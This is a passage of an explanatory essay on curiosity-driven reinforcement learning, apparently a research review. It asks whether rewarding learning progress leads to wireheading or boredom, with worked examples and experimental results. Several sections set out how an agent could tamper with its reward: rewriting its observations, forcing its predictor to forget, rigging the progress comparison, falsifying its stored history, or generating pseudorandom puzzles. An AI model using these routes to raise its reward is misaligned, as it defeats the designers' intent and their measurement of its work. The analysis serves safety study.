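# Does rewarding an agent for learning progress lead to wireheading or boredom?

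## Curiosity rewards, and what wireheading and boredom mean for them

In curiosity-driven learning, an artificial agent rewards itself for encountering or learning something new. The agent computes this reward from its own states, usually by comparing what it predicted with what it then observed. One version, from 1991, gives a reward only when the agent's predictions improve. Supporters expect this to turn the agent away from random noise and from whatever it has already mastered. Critics reply that the agent can get the same reward with less effort by inventing puzzles for itself or interfering with the measurement of its progress. They add that the reward may run out anyway, or that the agent may get it from novelties nobody wanted it to study.

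Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts on its environment, observes what happens and receives a number, the reward. Over many trials it changes its behaviour to maximise the sum of its future rewards, usually giving distant rewards less weight than near ones. In the standard picture, the reward comes from a "critic" in the environment, which a programmer has written for one particular problem, such as winning at backgammon. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, placed the critic inside the organism instead. A pat on the head, for example, works as a reward only because the animal's brain turns it into one. They hoped that a single built-in critic could serve for many problems, so that nobody would have to write a new one for each.

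An extrinsic reward comes from a task or a person, while an intrinsic reward is one the agent computes from its own states. Intrinsic reward is useful in practice because extrinsic reward is often too rare to learn from. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put an agent in a simulated nine-room maze, in the room farthest from the goal, and gave it one point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. With only that reward, the agent never found the goal in any trial. With a curiosity reward added, it typically ended up reaching the goal every time. Researchers usually combine the two rewards by multiplying the intrinsic one by a weight and adding it to the extrinsic one, as Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) do in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*. When the extrinsic reward is zero almost everywhere, the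 intrinsic reward determines what the agent does.

### A predictor and a controller

A curious agent of this kind has two parts. The predictor models the agent's observations and improves with data. The controller chooses actions and learns to choose those that bring reward. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) describes an early design in which the controller chooses actions that lead to situations where it has learned to expect the predictor to learn something.

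Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, gives the example of a world with red and blue boxes. Every red box holds a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box holds white noise. The controller only has to discover that opening the next red box improves the predictor, which does not require understanding geometry. It can then apply that policy to boxes it has never seen.

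This division of labour can lead to wireheading. The predictor is trained to reduce its errors, while the controller is trained to increase a reward calculated from those errors. The controller's training doesn't require it to help the predictor learn if another action raises the reward faster, so the risk depends heavily on how the reward is defined.

### What to pay for

An agent rewarded only for accurate predictions would do best in a dark, empty room, where nothing happens and every prediction comes true. This "dark room" is best known as an objection to the free-energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which holds that organisms act to minimise surprise. Defenders of the theory answer that surprise is always relative to an agent's own model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* argues that agents have prior beliefs, some of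 them innate, such as an aversion to dehydration, and that most agents would find it very surprising to sit locked in a dark room. This answer may well rescue the theory as an account of animals, but it relies on the agent having expectations about how its life ought to go. A reward for accuracy doesn't include such expectations, so an agent with only that reward would still do well to stay in the dark room.

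The opposite choice is to reward the agent for prediction error, on the optimistic assumption that it will go where its predictor is weak and that the predictor will then improve. Schmidhuber's own 1990 system worked this way, and he has since pointed out the drawback that some errors never go away. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent cannot predict each pixel, so its error stays high and it keeps watching, although the leaves have no bearing on anything it might do. The standard name for a source of endless randomness that traps an agent this way is the noisy TV.

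Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment by putting a television in their maze and giving the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently when the experiment ran long enough. Even without real randomness, an agent can have prediction errors it never eliminates if its learning algorithm is weak or it sees only part of the scene.

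Learning progress is the reduction in the predictor's error due to learning. In the simplest version, the agent measures the predictor's error on an observation, trains the predictor on that observation, and subtracts the new error from the old one. Schmidhuber later generalised the idea to compression progress, the number of bits the agent saves when it re-encodes its stored history. The agent should get no reward for learning progress in a dark room, where the error is already zero, or in front of a noisy TV, where the error stays high.

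Suppose an agent visits a fair coin, a blank wall and a learnable pattern four times each. Its error on each visit is the surprisal of what it sees, which *Novelty or Surprise?* defines as minus the logarithm of the probability of the outcome. Using base 2 logarithms, which give surprisal in bits, the error for the coin is 1 bit on every toss, because the best available prediction gives each side a probability of one half. The error for the wall is always zero. The error for the pattern is 1.0 bit on the first visit, then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, by which time the predictor assigns the correct outcome a probability of about 93%.

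| | Cost per visit (bits) | Reward for accuracy (minus the cost) | Prediction-error reward | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 1, 1, 1, 1 | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| Blank wall | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pattern | 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | −2.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

An agent rewarded for accuracy chooses the wall, one rewarded for prediction error chooses the coin, and only one rewarded for learning progress chooses the pattern. The pattern's total reward of 0.9 bits is the sum of the three falls in prediction error between visits (0.4, 0.3 and 0.2). The intermediate errors cancel in this sum, so the total equals the first error minus the last and can never exceed 1 bit, however long the agent stays. After the fourth visit, only 0.1 bits of reward remain. Under prediction-error reward, the coin yields 1 bit per toss indefinitely.

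The zero reward for the coin is slightly idealised, because it assumes a predictor that starts by expecting even odds. A predictor that began 90% sure of heads would have an average loss of about 1.74 bits per toss, and would receive a one-time reward of roughly 0.74 bits for learning that the coin is fair. More seriously, a practical agent has to estimate its progress from single, noisy observations.

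In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) compared curiosity rewards on a grid of 900 cells. In half of the cells the agent saw a fixed image of 200 black-or-white pixels, and in the other half it saw a new random image on every visit. They measured the predictor's average error on the fixed half after 35,000 steps, over five runs. With prediction-error reward the error was 7.114. Guessing one half for every pixel would score about 7.07, so the predictor had learned nothing useful about the cells it could have learned. With the one-step form of learning progress the error fell to 2.939. Although learning progress is the right reward in principle, an agent that wandered at random with no reward did better, at 2.348. Bhaskara and Wang point out that random wandering is a strong competitor on an open grid without obstacles, and they attribute the result for learning progress to the noisiness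 of a single before-and-after comparison.

### Wireheading, and what there is to manipulate

The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected natural rewards such as food. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, apply the term to machines. A wireheading agent manipulates the measurement of its reward instead of doing the work the reward was meant to encourage. In a demonstration in *AIXIjs* (2017), one square on a grid lets an agent that steps on it modify its own sensors, so that every later observation comes with a reward of about 10¹⁶. Stepping on the square is rational for an agent that maximises reward.

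*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses "wireheading" only for rewriting the code of the reward function and treats manipulation of the function's inputs as a separate problem, while *AIXIjs* also counts tampering with the sensors as wireheading. The broader definition is more useful for curious agents. In this sense, wireheading means raising the reward signal by manipulating either the observations or the measurement from which the agent computes it.

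Much bad behaviour is not wireheading, even in the broad sense. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, from reward gaming, in which it exploits a badly specified reward without interfering with that process. An agent in front of a noisy TV is gaming, because its errors are real and its reward correctly reflects them. The mistake was in choosing to reward errors. The distinction matters because, as Africa and Ting argue, gaming calls for a better specification of the reward, while wireheading calls for a design in which the agent cannot get control of the reward signal.

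An agent that earns learning progress has three things within reach that it might manipulate, and each has an innocent neighbour.

The controller's only job is to decide what to look at, so choosing data is not in itself manipulation. An agent that spent years working through a shelf of crossword books, when its designers wanted a map of the building, would be earning its reward in an unwanted but legitimate way. It may be manipulation, however, when the agent makes or alters data for the sake of the reward. The extreme case is the delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Under Africa and Ting's criterion, an honest action affects what the agent observes only by changing the state of the world, whereas a wireheading action affects the observation directly, whatever state the world is in. Rewriting the camera's output is therefore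 wireheading, but drawing an endless series of easy patterns on a wall is not, because the wall changes and the camera records it accurately. I don't think the criterion can settle whether an agent that gets its reward from its own wall drawings has cheated.

An agent might also wirehead through its predictor. In the example above, the pattern yields almost no more reward after four visits. If the controller could make the predictor forget the pattern, the next four visits would yield another 0.9 bits, and the agent could repeat this indefinitely unless the reward calculation subtracted the loss from forgetting. By contrast, an agent that always picks the subjects its predictor learns fastest, however useless they are, at least ends up with a predictor that has learned more than before.

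An agent could also tamper with the calculation that scores its learning. A reward function is typically a program on a nearby computer, as *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains, and a reward-maximising agent may have a reason to tamper with its code or output. A curious agent could overwrite the result, or it could rig the comparison by testing the old predictor on hard data and the new one on easy data, so that the score shows progress when the predictor has learned nothing. An agent can also exploit a crude measure without tampering with it. If the score adds up bits over every pixel, studying a large expanse of patterned wallpaper earns more reward than studying a small lever that opens a door. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward will not be inclined to stop, which is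 a reason to worry about all of these routes, including those that involve no tampering.

### Boredom as a fault and as a feature

In this literature, an agent is "bored" with something when it no longer gets intrinsic reward from it. The word does not imply that the agent has feelings. "Boredom-driven collapse" is not an established term, and people who worry about it could mean either of two quite different outcomes.

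One is satiation, where nothing within the agent's reach yields further learning progress and the reward falls to zero. Schmidhuber acknowledges that intrinsic rewards vanish where the predictor becomes perfect, and that any learning method for the controller has to cope with this. The bounded total in the four-visit example illustrates this on a small scale.

The other is the endless pursuit of trivial novelty, where the agent keeps earning reward for things that are new and learnable but that people wouldn't consider worth knowing. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a television that steps through an infinite set of new images. Even a curiosity bonus that keeps an agent from fixating on a screen flipping at random between a few preset pictures could still hold it in front of this one forever. Rewarding learning progress would not prevent this if each new image improved the predictor a little.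 A satiated agent would probably look idle or aimless, while one caught by trivial novelty would look busy, so a remedy for one problem could easily make the other worse.

Designers build ordinary boredom into agents on purpose. Schmidhuber compares his agents to an infant who tires both of things it already understands and of things it cannot understand, and so moves on to what it can learn next. An agent in a dark room likewise has a reason to leave, because it soon has nothing left to learn there. Boredom can also keep an agent alive. Burda and colleagues trained agents on video games with a prediction-error reward and no score, and found that the agents avoided dying because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well.

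The playroom experiment of Chentanez and colleagues shows the effect. The room contained a light switch, a ball, a bell, blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey that cried out only if the bell rang while the music was on and the room was dark. Making the monkey cry out took fourteen steps. The agent earned intrinsic reward for changes in light or sound that it had failed to predict. It discovered the light switch early and flicked it many times, until it could predict the result and the reward shrank. It then moved on to harder things, but it kept using the switch because it needed the light on to find the music block and off to make the monkey cry out.

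## The case that learning progress resists noise and stagnation

Schmidhuber turned to learning progress because of a fault in his own earlier agent. The 1990 agent's predictor was a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory of past inputs from step to step, and its controller received reward in proportion to the predictor's errors. This agent already had a kind of boredom. Schmidhuber wrote a year later that the controller creates situations that the predictor gets wrong. As the predictor learns from them, its errors and the controller's reward shrink, and the controller moves on to other situations. Both the curiosity and the boredom come from the same learning algorithm that would pursue an ordinary goal.

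Schmidhuber saw that this agent got stuck on randomness and also had no way to learn easy material before hard material. A relationship that would take the predictor weeks to learn produces more reward than one it could learn in minutes, because the errors are larger and last longer.

### From errors to improvements

The 1991 design adds a confidence module, a network that learns to estimate how reliable the predictor is in each situation. The agent updates this estimate after every observation, and the controller's reward is the increase in estimated reliability. The controller is trained to maximise the sum of future increases, with distant ones counting for less. Random parts of the world produce large prediction errors, but once the confidence module has learned that the predictor is unreliable there, its estimate stops changing and the reward stops.

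Schmidhuber also described a version without a confidence module, in which an extra network learns to predict how much learning will change the predictor's output. The reward is the size of the predicted change. Suppose the predictor gives a fair coin a 0.5 chance of heads and moves a tenth of the way towards each outcome it sees. Heads would raise its output by 0.05 and tails would lower it by 0.05, so the expected change is zero. If the coin always landed heads, the output would rise by 0.05, then by 0.045, and so on, always in the same direction. The extra network averages the signed changes, and the agent takes the absolute value afterwards. If the absolute values were taken first, the agent would receive a reward of 0.05 per toss of the fair coin indefinitely, which is the noisy-TV problem again.

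Schmidhuber tested a curious agent of this general type in an artificial world of 100 states, some of which reacted predictably and some at random. He scored the predictor only on the predictable reactions. Its error fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random, because the curious agent soon concentrated on the states where it could still improve. This is encouraging, but he compared the agent only with random exploration. The experiment doesn't show how the 1990 agent would have done in the same world, so it is stronger evidence for directed exploration than for rewarding improvements instead of errors.

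### The reward as bits saved

An agent that can predict most of a record can store it in fewer bits, because it needs to keep only the exceptions. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) uses this link between prediction and compression to restate learning progress as progress in compression. Its example of a discovery is the law of gravity, which is short but allows anyone who knows it to describe many falling apples more briefly than before.

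Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives the reward for the step from time t to time t+1. In its simplest form it is

r(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1))

The history h(≤t+1) is everything the agent has stored up to time t+1, including every input, action and reward. The compressor p(t) is the agent's program for encoding that history before it learns from the latest step, and p(t+1) is the program afterwards. C(p, h) is the number of bits p uses to encode h, so lower is better. The reward is the number of bits that learning saves, and it is negative if learning makes the compressor worse.

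Both compressors have to encode the same history, so that only a change in the compressor can produce a difference in encoded length. If an agent scored each compressor only on the latest picture, it could look at a screen of static that takes 1,000 bits to encode, turn to a blank wall that takes almost none, and record a saving of nearly 1,000 bits without having learned anything. Scoring the old compressor on the old history and the new one on the longer history is no better, because a longer history usually takes more bits to encode, and real progress could look like a loss.

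Memorisation is still a loophole. A compressor that has memorised a screen of static can reproduce it perfectly, and a score based only on prediction errors would count this as progress. Schmidhuber deals with this by also counting the length of the compressor itself. Memorising 1,000 random bits makes the program about 1,000 bits longer, which cancels the gain from predicting them. He also gives a variant that adds the logarithm of the running time, so that halving the running time counts as much as making the compressor one bit shorter.

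Summing the formula over the agent's whole life makes it clearer what the reward favours. Call the extra bits that the current compressor needs for a new observation its arrival cost. At each step, the old compressor's cost for the longer history is its cost for the shorter history plus the arrival cost of the new observation. The cost for the shorter history cancels against the amount subtracted one step earlier. Apart from a constant for the program the agent started with, the lifetime reward is therefore

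total reward = (sum of all arrival costs) − (cost of the whole history under the final compressor)

An observation adds to this total only if the agent's model predicts it poorly when it arrives and well by the end. Forgetting something and relearning it gains nothing overall, because forgetting produces a negative reward. But the total doesn't depend on where an observation came from, so puzzles the agent makes for itself could be a problem.

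### Red boxes, blue boxes and useful boredom

Suppose that each of the red and blue boxes from the previous section shows a grid of 1,000 black or white squares. A blue box contains white noise, which takes 1,000 bits to store at first and just as many later, so the agent earns no reward. A red box contains a simple pattern. It also takes 1,000 bits at first, but once the compressor has found the rule behind the pattern, it might need only 60, for a reward of 940. If the agent opens the same red box again, the compressor needs only a few bits to record that the old pattern has reappeared, so the agent can earn almost no further reward.

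Mastered material therefore stops yielding reward, just as noise does, but a red box with a new pattern still offers up to 940 bits of it. If all the patterns belong to one family, the compressor will eventually learn the family too, and each new box will take fewer bits to encode from the start and yield less reward.

Schmidhuber regards the resulting boredom as useful because the agent has limited computing time, and could use the time it spends on static or on a pattern it already knows to improve its compressor instead. He gives the example of choosing a song, where the best choice is unfamiliar enough to contain a surprise but familiar enough for the listener to learn the new regularity quickly. That choice depends on what the listener already knows, which is why twelve-tone music appeals more to people who have studied it.

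This is also Schmidhuber's answer to one kind of stagnation. He contrasts his agents with EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's discovery program, which had a fixed, hand-written measure of how interesting a concept was. According to Schmidhuber, that measure became less appropriate as EURISKO built new concepts out of old ones. An agent rewarded for compression progress keeps revising what counts as interesting, because the reward depends on what it already knows and what it currently finds easy to learn. The argument seems right, but it shows only that the measure of interest won't go out of date, not that the world will always contain something that scores well on it.

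Schmidhuber acknowledges that the theory has drawbacks. One is that what counts as noise depends on the compressor. A very short program can generate the decimal digits of π, but they are noise to a simple statistical learner, which can't do better than guessing the next digit. The reward that turns the agent away from static will also turn it away from any subject whose regularities its learning algorithm can't find, or that requires a long effort before the first improvement, and mathematics could be such a subject.

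The declining reward also makes the controller's task harder. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume that an action that earned a high reward will keep earning it, but here the reward shrinks as the agent learns. A good controller has to predict this decline, and Schmidhuber notes that the traditional algorithms are not guaranteed to behave optimally in this situation. This was not a problem in his 1991 toy world, because the agent continually updated its estimates from recent experience. He also concedes that one can always construct a world in which curiosity makes an agent perform worse.

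Learning progress is also hard to measure. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, who works on curiosity in robots, and his colleagues objected that comparing the error just before and just after a single experience is sensitive to chance fluctuations and fails for systems that can memorise an example in one go. Schmidhuber replied that his 1991 system was designed for such fluctuations, since the small changes that noise causes in the predictor cancel out. He added that his later theory avoids the problem by scoring compressors on the entire history.

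The reply works for the theory, but re-encoding a lifetime of data after every step is impractical. Schmidhuber suggests doing some of it during "sleep" phases, but this delays the reward and makes it harder for the controller to learn which action produced it. His implementations used only part of the history. A practical agent therefore has to estimate its progress from limited data. Bhaskara and Wang ran into this difficulty when their one-step version of learning progress did worse than random wandering.

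### What the noisy TV established

The television maze of Burda and colleagues is now best seen as the historical demonstration of the noise problem. They built it because the problem had not appeared in the 48 Atari games in the same study.

More training doesn't remove the problem. The reward in that study was the surprisal of the next observation, or in practice the squared error of the prediction. Suppose the television has eight channels and each press of the button selects one at random. A perfect predictor assigns each channel its true probability of one eighth and still receives 3 bits of surprisal per press, since −log₂(1/8) = 3. The average surprisal for a perfect predictor is the entropy of the outcome, which measures how random the outcome is. With squared error, the best prediction is the average of the possible pictures, and the remaining error is their variance.

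For an imperfect predictor, the average surprisal has two parts:

average surprisal = entropy of the outcome + gap between the predictor and the truth

The predictor in the previous section that was 90% sure of heads lost 1 bit per toss to entropy and about 0.74 bits to the gap. Learning can close the gap but not reduce the entropy. A prediction-error reward includes both, so once the agent has learned all it can, it prefers whatever has the highest entropy. A learning-progress reward subtracts the new error from the old one. The entropy is in both errors and cancels, so the reward is the amount by which the gap has shrunk.

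Burda and colleagues tried two ways of summarising images before making predictions, and the television slowed the agent with both. One keeps the features that help to work out which action the agent took, so that the agent ignores things it can't influence, such as leaves in the wind. This probably gave little protection here because the agent was changing the channel, and a sudden change of picture is good evidence that it had pressed the button.

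### Removing the noise by other means

Mavor-Parker and colleagues remove the entropy term without using learning progress, by estimating it and subtracting it. Their network predicts both the next observation and its variance, and the reward is the squared prediction error minus a multiple of the predicted variance. For a pixel that is black (0) or white (1) at random, the best guess is 0.5 and the squared error is always 0.25. Once the network correctly predicts a variance of 0.25, subtracting it in full leaves a reward of zero, but until then the television still attracts the agent. The network can also overestimate the variance by treating error that more training would remove as randomness, which reduces the reward for things the agent could have learned.

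*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) treats each outcome as the joint result of the situation, the agent's action and a hidden chance factor. After the agent has seen the outcome, a network summarises the part that nobody could have predicted, and the predictor receives this summary as an additional input. The remaining error reflects only what the predictor could have learned to predict. With a random television, the summary would contain the channel that came up, and the agent would have no reason to keep watching once it could predict the picture from the channel. If the summary also contained anything predictable from the situation and the action, the predictor could copy the answer, and the agent would lose its curiosity about learnable things as well. Training therefore pushes the summary to be statistically independent of the situation and the action.

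Both methods avoid having to detect an improvement, but they must learn a separate description of the randomness, and the agent behaves unreliably until that description is good.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, returned to learning progress with a method that they call Learning Progress Monitoring, or LPM. It uses two networks. The dynamics model is the predictor, which takes the current observation and action and predicts the next observation. The error model takes the same inputs and predicts how large the error of the previous version of the dynamics model would have been. The reward is

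r = g(o, a) − log MSE

where o is the current observation, a is the action, g(o, a) is the error model's estimate of the old logarithmic error, and MSE is the mean squared error of the current dynamics model on the observation that actually followed.

At every step, the agent acts, observes the result and calculates the current dynamics model's error. It stores the experience to train the dynamics model and adds the error to a fixed-length queue used to train the error model. After a set number of steps, it updates both networks together. The errors in the queue come from the dynamics model before the update, so the error model always describes the dynamics model's earlier performance. The intrinsic reward stays at zero until the queue is full.

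Suppose the old dynamics model had a mean squared error of 0.4 when the agent pulled a lever, and the new one has an error of 0.2. The reward is the natural logarithm of 0.4 minus that of 0.2, or about 0.69. If the average error for a television is 0.25 both before and after the update, the reward averages roughly zero, though individual screens can still give a small positive or negative reward by chance.

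Because of the logarithm, the reward depends on proportional improvement. Cutting the error from 0.004 to 0.002 gives the same reward, 0.69, as cutting it from 0.4 to 0.2. In principle, an agent could therefore keep getting reward by refining predictions that are already excellent, at least where no noise limits how far the error can fall.

LPM also departs from Schmidhuber's rule of comparing the old and new models on the same data. The current model's error comes from the observation the agent has just made, while the old model's error is an average inferred from earlier observations in similar situations. This takes fewer computing resources than keeping the old model and running it again, and it smooths out some of the noise. But the comparison is valid only if the situation hasn't changed. If a television's static became fainter between updates, the error would fall and the agent would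 receive a reward for progress without having learned anything.

#### What the theory guarantees

Hou and colleagues relate their reward to information gain, which here is the distance between the agent's beliefs about the right model before and after seeing some data. Their theorem has three parts:

- The reward is at least as large as the information gain divided by a positive constant c.
- If the information gain is zero, the reward is zero.
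- If the reward is zero, the information gain is zero, provided that different error levels correspond to different likelihoods.

The first part follows from two inequalities. Information gain is the average log-likelihood of the data under the agent's new beliefs, minus the logarithm of the data's overall probability under its old beliefs. That logarithm is at least as large as the average log-likelihood under the old beliefs, so replacing it with this average cannot decrease the difference. Replacing the average under the new beliefs with the log-likelihood of the best-fitting model cannot decrease it either. The theorem takes log-likelihood to be −c times the logarithm of the error, plus a constant, so the resulting upper bound on information gain is c times the reward.

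Hou and colleagues call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. If c is 1, the theorem allows a reward of 5 where the information gain is 1 and a reward of 2 where the information gain is 2, so a controller would choose the less informative option. The theorem does guarantee that the agent won't miss information altogether and won't get any reward where there is nothing to learn.

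The first term of the reward averages over the possible old models. If the agent instead compared its new model with a single old model, that old model might happen to fit the data unusually well, and the reward could be negative even though the agent had gained information. A further theorem shows that averaging rules this out.

Neither theorem quite matches the practical algorithm. The theorems average over many possible models, weighted by the agent's prior beliefs, whereas the error model averages over recent observations made with one model. The theorems also assume independent Gaussian noise of constant size, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to say how well they hold otherwise. Much of the noise in the experiments consists of randomly chosen photographs, which do not fit that assumption. The case for LPM therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

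#### The digit test and the maze

The simplest test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. An image of a 0 always led to the same image, while an image of a 1 led to a randomly chosen image of a digit from 2 to 9. The LPM reward for both kinds of transition fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The noise-subtracting method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues took about 400 steps, and until then it gave a higher reward for the random transition, so an agent would have favoured it. EDT, which rewards observations that differ from earlier ones, continued to give a higher reward for the random transition.

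The maze had three rooms in the shape of an N, with 2,176 reachable states, and the agent saw it through colour images of 160 by 120 pixels. The agent had no task and was scored on the number of different states it visited. Hou and colleagues ran the experiment ten times in each of three versions. The first had no noise. In the second, a wall of the middle room showed new random pixels at every step. In the third, choosing the idle action replaced the agent's true view with a random photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

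LPM visited the most states in both noisy versions, averaging 1,434.0 when the wall was noisy and 1,340.0 when the idle action produced photographs. In the version without noise, EDT visited the most, with 1,276.1. The paper's text says LPM had the highest coverage in all three versions, but this is inconsistent with the reported averages. LPM's overall average was 1,347.6, so if the three versions count equally, it must have visited about 1,269 states without noise, slightly fewer than EDT. Overall, LPM led the second-best method by 95.3 states, or 7.6%.

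LPM covered about 165 more maze states with a noisy wall than without one, which is odd because noise shouldn't help exploration. That difference is larger than LPM's average lead over its closest competitor, which suggests some caution about small differences in these results.

#### The price of robustness

The clearest numbers come from a version of Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a car with a weak engine has to build up momentum in a valley. Hou and colleagues divided the car's positions and speeds into 100 cells and measured the percentage that each method visited, over five runs. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers.

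They compared LPM with several kinds of methods. Some reward errors in predicting features that the agent can influence, and others reward errors in imitating a second network whose random settings never change. Another rewards disagreement among several predictors, which should disagree about unfamiliar things but agree on the average of a noisy one. EDT and EME reward states that differ from those seen earlier in the same episode.

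| Method | Coverage without noise (%) | Coverage with noise (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12.4 |
| Disagreement among predictors | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33.1 |
| EDT | 82.2 | 53.5 | 34.9 |
| EME | 89.2 | 32.5 | 63.6 |
| Errors in imitating a random network | 45.5 | 28.0 | 38.5 |
| Errors minus estimated noise | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60.0 |
| Errors in controllable features | 90.9 | 12.8 | 85.9 |

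LPM lost the least coverage and came first in the noisy version. But it led disagreement among predictors by only six percentage points, and its results varied by 14.6 points either way, so five runs are not enough to separate the two with confidence. Without noise, LPM came fifth of seven. Rewarding learning progress seems to be a disadvantage when there is no noise to avoid, perhaps because the agent has to wait for an improvement before it gets any reward, while other methods reward it for unfamiliar states immediately.

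The method based on controllable features fell from 90.9% to 12.8%, which fits the explanation given above for Burda and colleagues' maze. Filtering out whatever the agent can't influence doesn't remove noise that the agent's own action produces.

#### Atari games

The Atari experiments, which included Space Invaders, Ms. Pac-Man and Up'n Down, combined the intrinsic reward with the game's own score. Hou and colleagues added two idle actions to each game. In the noisy version, these actions replaced the screen with a random photograph, as in the maze. LPM had the best score in four of six comparisons. Noise reduced its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, while its score in Ms. Pac-Man was 0.3% higher with noise. EME had the highest score in Space Invaders without noise, but its score fell to zero with noise.

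Hou and colleagues also tested LPM on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent must complete long sequences of actions before it scores any points. LPM reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while the method that imitates a random network needed 50 million. LPM's intrinsic reward declined gradually as the agent exhausted what it could reach, then rose sharply at about 20 million steps, when the agent entered a part of the game it hadn't seen before. We would expect this pattern from Schmidhuber's account of boredom, but it doesn't show that boredom drove the agent into the new area, because the game's score and random variation in its actions could also have taken it there.

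Together, the experiments make a good case that learning progress can resist noise in practice as well as in theory, which Bhaskara and Wang's result for the one-step version had put in doubt. It is less clear which part of LPM is responsible. None of the competing methods was an older form of learning progress, so the comparisons don't show how much the error model contributes. LPM needs fairly little compute, since running its two networks takes about as much as running Mavor-Parker and colleagues' two-output predictor and much less than running an ensemble.

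### People choosing what to learn

Hou and colleagues took their inspiration from *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), in which volunteers divided their time freely among several guessing games. The games differed in difficulty, and one was random, so practice could not help. A person who looked for the most errors would have spent most of the session on the random game.

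The researchers fitted several mathematical models to the volunteers' choices. The models that fitted best included both people's rate of correct answers, which they used to avoid games that were too easy, and their recent improvement. Hou and colleagues present this as a finding from neuroscience, though the evidence comes from choices, not brain measurements. The result makes it plausible that learning progress is one of the things people track, but it doesn't support the idea that they maximise learning progress alone.

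### What the agents were able to change

None of the agents in these noise experiments could interfere with its memory or its score. The agent in the 1991 test could only move around its world. Burda and colleagues' agent could change the channel, but the television was an object in the maze and the agent saw it accurately. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, no action affected the stored experiences, the queue of past errors, the settings of either network or the subtraction that produced the reward.

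The sensors are less straightforward. When an agent in the maze or in an Atari game chose the idle action, the photograph replaced its view regardless of what was happening around it. In Mountain Car, the extra control also stopped the car. By Africa and Ting's criterion, these agents had a very crude delusion box, because the action changed the observation directly rather than by changing the world.

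But the box could only produce random images, which yield no lasting learning progress, so the agent had no reason to keep using it. A harder test would connect the same action to an endless supply of new and easy patterns, or would let the agent choose what to show itself. Each false image would then be hard to model at first and easy soon afterwards, like the contents of a red box, and the formula would reward the agent for staying.

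Schmidhuber's theory doesn't address a controller that can write to its own stored history, because it assumes that history is a true record. Schmidhuber calls the data "holy" and tells designers never to throw any of it away, since it is the only basis for everything the agent can know. But the reward gives the controller no reason to follow this instruction. Such a controller could earn reward by filling its history with patterns that its compressor was about to learn.

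## The objection that an agent can make its own puzzles

An agent doesn't have to falsify its history to fill it with patterns that its compressor is about to learn. It could build a machine that produces such patterns, watch the machine through an honest camera and earn the same reward. This objection to compression progress rests on six premises:

1. The reward counts the bits saved on the stored history, whatever the source of the data.
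2. The agent's actions help to determine what enters that history.
3. Some data are cheap to produce and look random to an observer with limited computing power, but shrink to almost nothing once the observer learns a short secret.
4. The agent can arrange to see the data first and the secret afterwards.
5. It can repeat this with a new secret, and earlier rounds don't make later ones any easier.
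6. Nothing else within its reach yields more reward for the same effort.

Without the premise about effort, the objection would show only that an agent could spend its life this way, and not that it would.

The theory allows the agent to make its own data. Schmidhuber describes curiosity as a desire to "create or discover" regular data, and his 2007 paper describes a drive towards actions that produce unknown but quickly learnable regularities. An agent that makes its own puzzles fits both descriptions.

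Suitable data are also easy to produce. A pseudorandom number generator is a short program that turns a small random number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) reports that Steve Rayhawk based the objection on such a generator in a 2009 personal communication. In Rayhawk's thought experiment, a generator produces 2ⁿ bits from an n-bit seed, which the agent doesn't know but can look up. Until it looks up the seed, an agent with limited computing power needs about 2ⁿ bits to store the sequence. Afterwards it needs only the seed and the generator. With a 20-bit seed, 1,048,576 bits shrink to 20 plus a short program, and every bit added to the seed doubles the length of the sequence. Looks comments that most people would find this kind of progress very uninteresting.

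### The exchange at the Singularity Summit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put a similar case to Schmidhuber in person. In his version, the agent builds a device that encrypts a stream of ones and zeros, scrambling it so that only someone with the key can read it. The device later reveals the key.

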